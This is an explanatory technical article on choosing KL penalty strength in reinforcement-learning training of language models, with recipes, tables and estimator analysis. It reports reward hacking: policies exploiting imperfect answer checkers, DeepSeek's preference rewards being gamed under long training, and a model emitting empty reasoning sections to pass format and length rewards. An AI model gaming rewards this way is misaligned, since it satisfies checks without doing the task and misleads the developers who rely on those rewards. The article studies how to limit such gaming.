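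Unequal noise can also bias the choice of β. When a trainer predicts true reward from 1,000 labelled reference responses, the standard error is about 0.05 standard deviations of true reward at 0.5 nats and 0.23 at 2 nats. If several strengths are equally good, the noisiest estimate is the most likely to be the highest, so choosing the strength with the highest estimate tends to favour weak penalties.

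Labelling a fresh sample from the chosen policy gives an unbiased estimate of its win rate with that judge, but does not correct the judge's preferences. If the judge favours long answers, the regularization strength that produces the longest answers can score highest in the first comparison and just as high on the fresh sample.

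## What strengths do developers use, and when do they drop the penalty?

Published regularization strengths range from about 0.05 in early work with human feedback to zero in many recent recipes for tasks with checkable answers. Developers usually justify their choice with training speed, stability or benchmark results, and rarely with a measurement of reward error.

### From learned rewards to checked answers

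The early systems all trained against learned reward models. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 for summarization in 2020, and OpenAI set it to 0.02 for InstructGPT in 2022. In 2023, Meta used 0.01 for the smaller Llama 2 chat models and 0.005 for the larger ones.

Developers train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, largely on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result and supply the reward. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) compared this kind of reward with a learned reward model on a number puzzle. With the true reward and no penalty, PPO kept improving the policy. With the learned reward model, the policy improved for 2,500 steps and then became worse than it had been at the start. A strong KL penalty held back learning, and a weak one did not prevent the decline.

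DeepSeek kept a small penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a β of 0.001 for both R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and the first reinforcement learning stage of R1. DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps, because a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. If training had reached the exact optimum of the penalized objective in each of the 26 intervals in R1-Zero's 10,400 steps, the effective strength relative to the original model would have been 0.001/26, or about 0.00004.

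In a later stage, DeepSeek also trained R1 on learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. It found that longer training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking, so it used them only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. DeepSeek kept most of the earlier settings, so its main precaution against reward error was to limit training on these rewards rather than increase β.

Many other developers removed the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) did so in March 2025. Xiaomi's *MiMo* (2025), the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) and the Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) did the same. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists these 2026 examples: GLM-5, the Kimi models from K2 to K3, and his own team's TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) instead varies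 the strength by domain.

| Recipe | Reward | β | Reference | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Learned | 0.05 | Fixed | Keep variety, and stay near responses the reward model has seen |
| InstructGPT | Learned | 0.02 | Fixed | Limit overoptimization |
| Llama 2 | Learned | 0.01 or 0.005 | Fixed | Stability and less reward hacking |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Checked answers, with learned rewards at the end | 0.001 | Reset every 400 steps | Room to explore with stable training |
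| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Checked outcomes, with a judge model for general tasks | Varies; weak or zero for mathematics | – | Better results |
| DAPO | Checked answers | 0 | None | Long reasoning moves far from the initial model anyway |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Checked answers | 0 | None | Faster, more stable and more accurate |
| Skywork-OR1 | Checked answers | 0, after trying 0.001 | None | The penalty pulled the policy back to the reference |
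| MiMo | Checked answers | 0 | None | Better performance without instability |
| Olmo 3 | Checked answers and other tests | 0 | None | Freer updates, with no overoptimization |
| GLM-5 | Agent tasks | 0 | None | Faster improvement |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | Agent tasks | 0 | None | – |
| TMax | Terminal tasks | 0 | None | Higher reward |
| open-instruct (default) | Depends on the task | 0.05 | – | – |

The default in open-instruct, the Allen Institute's training software, is weak evidence of what developers use, because the institute trained Olmo 3 without a penalty. The open-instruct run that Lambert presents as healthy also has a β of zero.

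### How strong is the case for zero?

DAPO argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a reasoning model's behaviour can move far from the initial model's. Its results table shows accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rising from 30% to 50% as other techniques are added one at a time, but it does not isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

In Open-Reasoner-Zero's tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, training without any KL term gave the best average benchmark scores. Skywork's developers trained for one stage at β = 0.001, then continued from the same checkpoint with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the KL divergence fell quickly towards zero. Accuracy also levelled off, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1. But the survey also lists two projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that made large gains with the penalty.

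Removing the penalty sometimes makes training less stable. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. Lambert's team found that a small penalty made TMax's collapses less severe but also lowered its reward, and chose to use no penalty.

The exact solution helps explain why such small values are possible. Suppose a checker gives 1 to accepted answers and 0 to all others. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference policy restricted to accepted answers. If the reference passes 15.6% of the time, as R1-Zero initially did on AIME, the KL divergence of this policy from the reference is ln(1/0.156), or 1.9 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty subtracts only 0.002 points, so it barely affects the best achievable reward. The slower learning in the experiments must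 come from the path that training takes, which can diverge from the reference far more than necessary.

When the checker makes mistakes, a tiny β and a β of zero lead to different optimal policies. Suppose the reference solves a problem correctly 15% of the time and gets a wrong answer accepted 0.1% of the time. With a tiny β, the exact solution keeps the same ratio of correct to wrongly accepted answers, so about 0.7% of its answers exploit the checker. With no penalty, every policy whose answers all pass is optimal, including one that only exploits the checker, and the training process determines which one the developer gets.

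However, real training may stop far from the exact solution. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a KL limit keeps exploitation rare only when the limit is small and the reference rarely exploits the checker. The standard inequality behind this result bounds the increase in the probability of exploitation by √(KL/2), so it guarantees nothing once KL reaches 2 nats. Under idealized training from the reference, KL is at most the gain in reward divided by β, which is 500 nats for a gain of 0.5 at β = 0.001.

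### What checkers still get wrong

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because large-scale training tends to exploit them. Rule-based rewards reduce this problem but do not remove it.

DAPO's developers rewrote problems so that every answer was a whole number, because programs often misread formulas. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new problem asked for a + b + c. This can make a wrong answer look right, since (3 + √5)/2 and (5 + √3)/2 both become 10. The developers also found that punishing answers cut off at the length limit penalized sound reasoning. Ignoring those answers in training raised accuracy from 30% to 36%.

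R1's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so a random guess would earn the full reward 12.5% to 25% of the time. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

Rewards for format can also be exploited. The visual-spatial model sometimes produced an empty reasoning section followed by an answer, which satisfied the format check. When its developers added a reward for length, the model added more empty sections.

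### Why the coefficients are not comparable

R1's version of GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group of responses, but does not divide the KL penalty. If half the answers to a problem are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the reward, which has the same effect as halving β. If only one answer in 16 is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the effective β is about a quarter of the stated one. The penalty is therefore weakest on very hard and very easy problems. V3.2 and Olmo 3 do not divide by the standard deviation.

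Response length also matters when the penalty applies to total divergence over a response. At β = 0.05, a drift of 0.01 nats per token produces a penalty of 0.15 points over a 300-token chat reply and 5 points over 10,000 tokens of reasoning, which is five times the maximum reward from a 0-or-1 checker.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, in PPO, the reward usually arrives at the end of the response while the penalty applies at every token. DeepSeek notes that this can discourage long responses, and instead adds the KL term directly to the training loss. V3.2's loss averages both the reward and the penalty over the tokens in each response, so the balance between them stays the same.

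### Penalties that differ from their formulas

Programs estimate KL from sampled tokens. Let ρ be a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference. The common estimators are

k1 = ln ρ,

k2 = (ln ρ)²/2, and

k3 = 1/ρ − 1 + ln ρ.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) traces k1 to InstructGPT and k3 to DeepSeekMath, an earlier DeepSeek model. Both equal the KL divergence when averaged over the current policy's samples. Individual k1 values can be negative, but k3 values cannot.

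*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a good estimate of KL can still make a bad penalty. Changing a policy affects its divergence by changing both ρ for each response and how often each response occurs. Differentiating an estimator in the loss on fixed samples captures only the change in ρ.

The next table shows the resulting effect on a sampled response's probability. A positive number means the probability goes down, and a negative number means it goes up. Subtracting k1 from the reward, as PPO does, and putting k2 in the loss both give the correct effect.

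| Probability relative to the reference | Correct pull | k3 in the loss | k1 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times higher | 4.6 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 10 times higher | 2.3 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 times lower | −2.3 | −9 | 1 |
| 100 times lower | −4.6 | −99 | 1 |

When the k1 estimator of KL is used directly in the loss, its gradient gives every response the same weight, so it averages to zero. The program still reports a KL term, but the term only adds noise to the updates and doesn't penalize moving away from the reference policy.

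With k3 in the loss, the pull is 1 − π₀/π, which never exceeds 1, however much more likely a response becomes than it was under π₀. This makes it weak against the errors that a KL penalty should guard against. On average, k3 penalizes KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence with the two policies swapped. Its average gradient is the pull times the gradient of ln π, averaged over the current policy. The 1 contributes nothing to this average, and the rest is the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π).

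In the three-response example at β = 1, the best policy under the correct penalty produces the garbled summary 15% of the time and has a true reward of 0.18. With k3 in the loss instead, the best policy produces it 66% of the time and has a true reward of 0.04, less than half the reference policy's.

Liu and colleagues tested these versions on mathematics with β = 0.5, which is 500 times R1's coefficient. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 19.0% before training, 41.4% after training without a penalty, and 41.8% with k1 in the loss. It reached 31.4% with k3 and 29.6% with k2. The k1 result confirms that k1 in the loss does not restrain the policy. The k2 and k3 results show that a very strong penalty limits improvement on a task with a fairly accurate checker. At the same β, k2 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did.

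Reusing samples for several updates adds another error, because the samples come from an older policy. V3.2 corrects for this by multiplying k3 by the token's current probability divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Differentiating the whole product gives the correct gradient of KL(π ‖ π₀). DeepSeek made the change because the gradient of uncorrected k3 gives very large weight to tokens that have become much less likely than under the reference, which made training unstable.

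### Converting one coefficient

If both programs apply the penalty token by token, R1's β of 0.001 is equivalent to 0.0005 in V3.2's formula on a problem that the model solves half the time, because R1 divides the reward by 0.5 and V3.2 does not.

No single factor converts β from R1's estimator to the corrected one, because their relative pull depends on how much a token's probability has changed. For small changes, the two pull equally hard and the equivalent β is 0.0005. For a token that has become ten times as likely, R1's version has a pull of 0.9 and the corrected version 2.3, so the equivalent β is 0.0002. For a token that has become ten times less likely, the pulls are 9 and 2.3, so the equivalent β is 0.002. All three β values would double if the new program scored answers as 1 or −1, as DAPO does, instead of 1 or 0. These values don't account for R1's reference resets.

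### One penalty, several purposes

A strength that works for one purpose may not suit another. Ackermann and colleagues warn that recipes without a KL penalty risk reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned model or a language model judge. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on checked tasks and judge-scored tasks in the same stage, and reports that different domains benefit from different strengths. The theory would recommend a weaker penalty for mathematics, where the reward is more accurate, but DeepSeek's stated reason for varying the strength is performance, not reward error.

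Developers also want to preserve abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Lambert recounts that OpenAI added next-word training on pretraining text for InstructGPT to recover performance it had lost on public language benchmarks. He also describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that forgetting closely follows KL(π₀ ‖ π), measured on the new task. k3 in the loss penalizes this direction on average, so it may be better suited to preventing forgetting than to guarding against reward error. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the initial model even without a penalty, which may be one reason dropping the penalty often does little harm.

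For stable training, the policy mainly has to stay near the one that generated the samples. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch, with no trusted reference, and used a GRPO penalty of 0.04 toward the sampling policy. Without the penalty, errors increased during training when the reward came only at the end. Lambert expects this kind of control to matter more as agents take many steps with tools. TMax was stable in tasks with fewer than five turns and became less stable beyond ten. Several 2026 recipes therefore ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the program that generates responses and the one that trains on them. Like a trust region, this does not limit the total distance from the initial policy.

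DAPO's developers kept the model's responses more varied without a KL penalty by raising the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28. They had found that ordinary clipping lets a token with a probability of 1% rise only to 1.2% in one update, while it hardly restricts a token that is already at 90%. When R1 began mixing languages in its reasoning, DeepSeek added a reward for using the right language and accepted a slight loss of performance.

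### What the leading laboratories do not disclose

DAPO's developers complained in 2025 that OpenAI and DeepSeek had concealed key details of how they trained o1 and R1. DeepSeek's paper now gives R1's KL coefficient and the schedule for resetting its reference policy. There appear to be no public figures for the regularization strength or KL budget of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or for how either differs between tasks with checkable answers and tasks scored by a learned reward model.

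Total KL per response would be easier to compare across recipes than the penalty coefficient, especially if reported with trusted measurements of true reward at several points in training.
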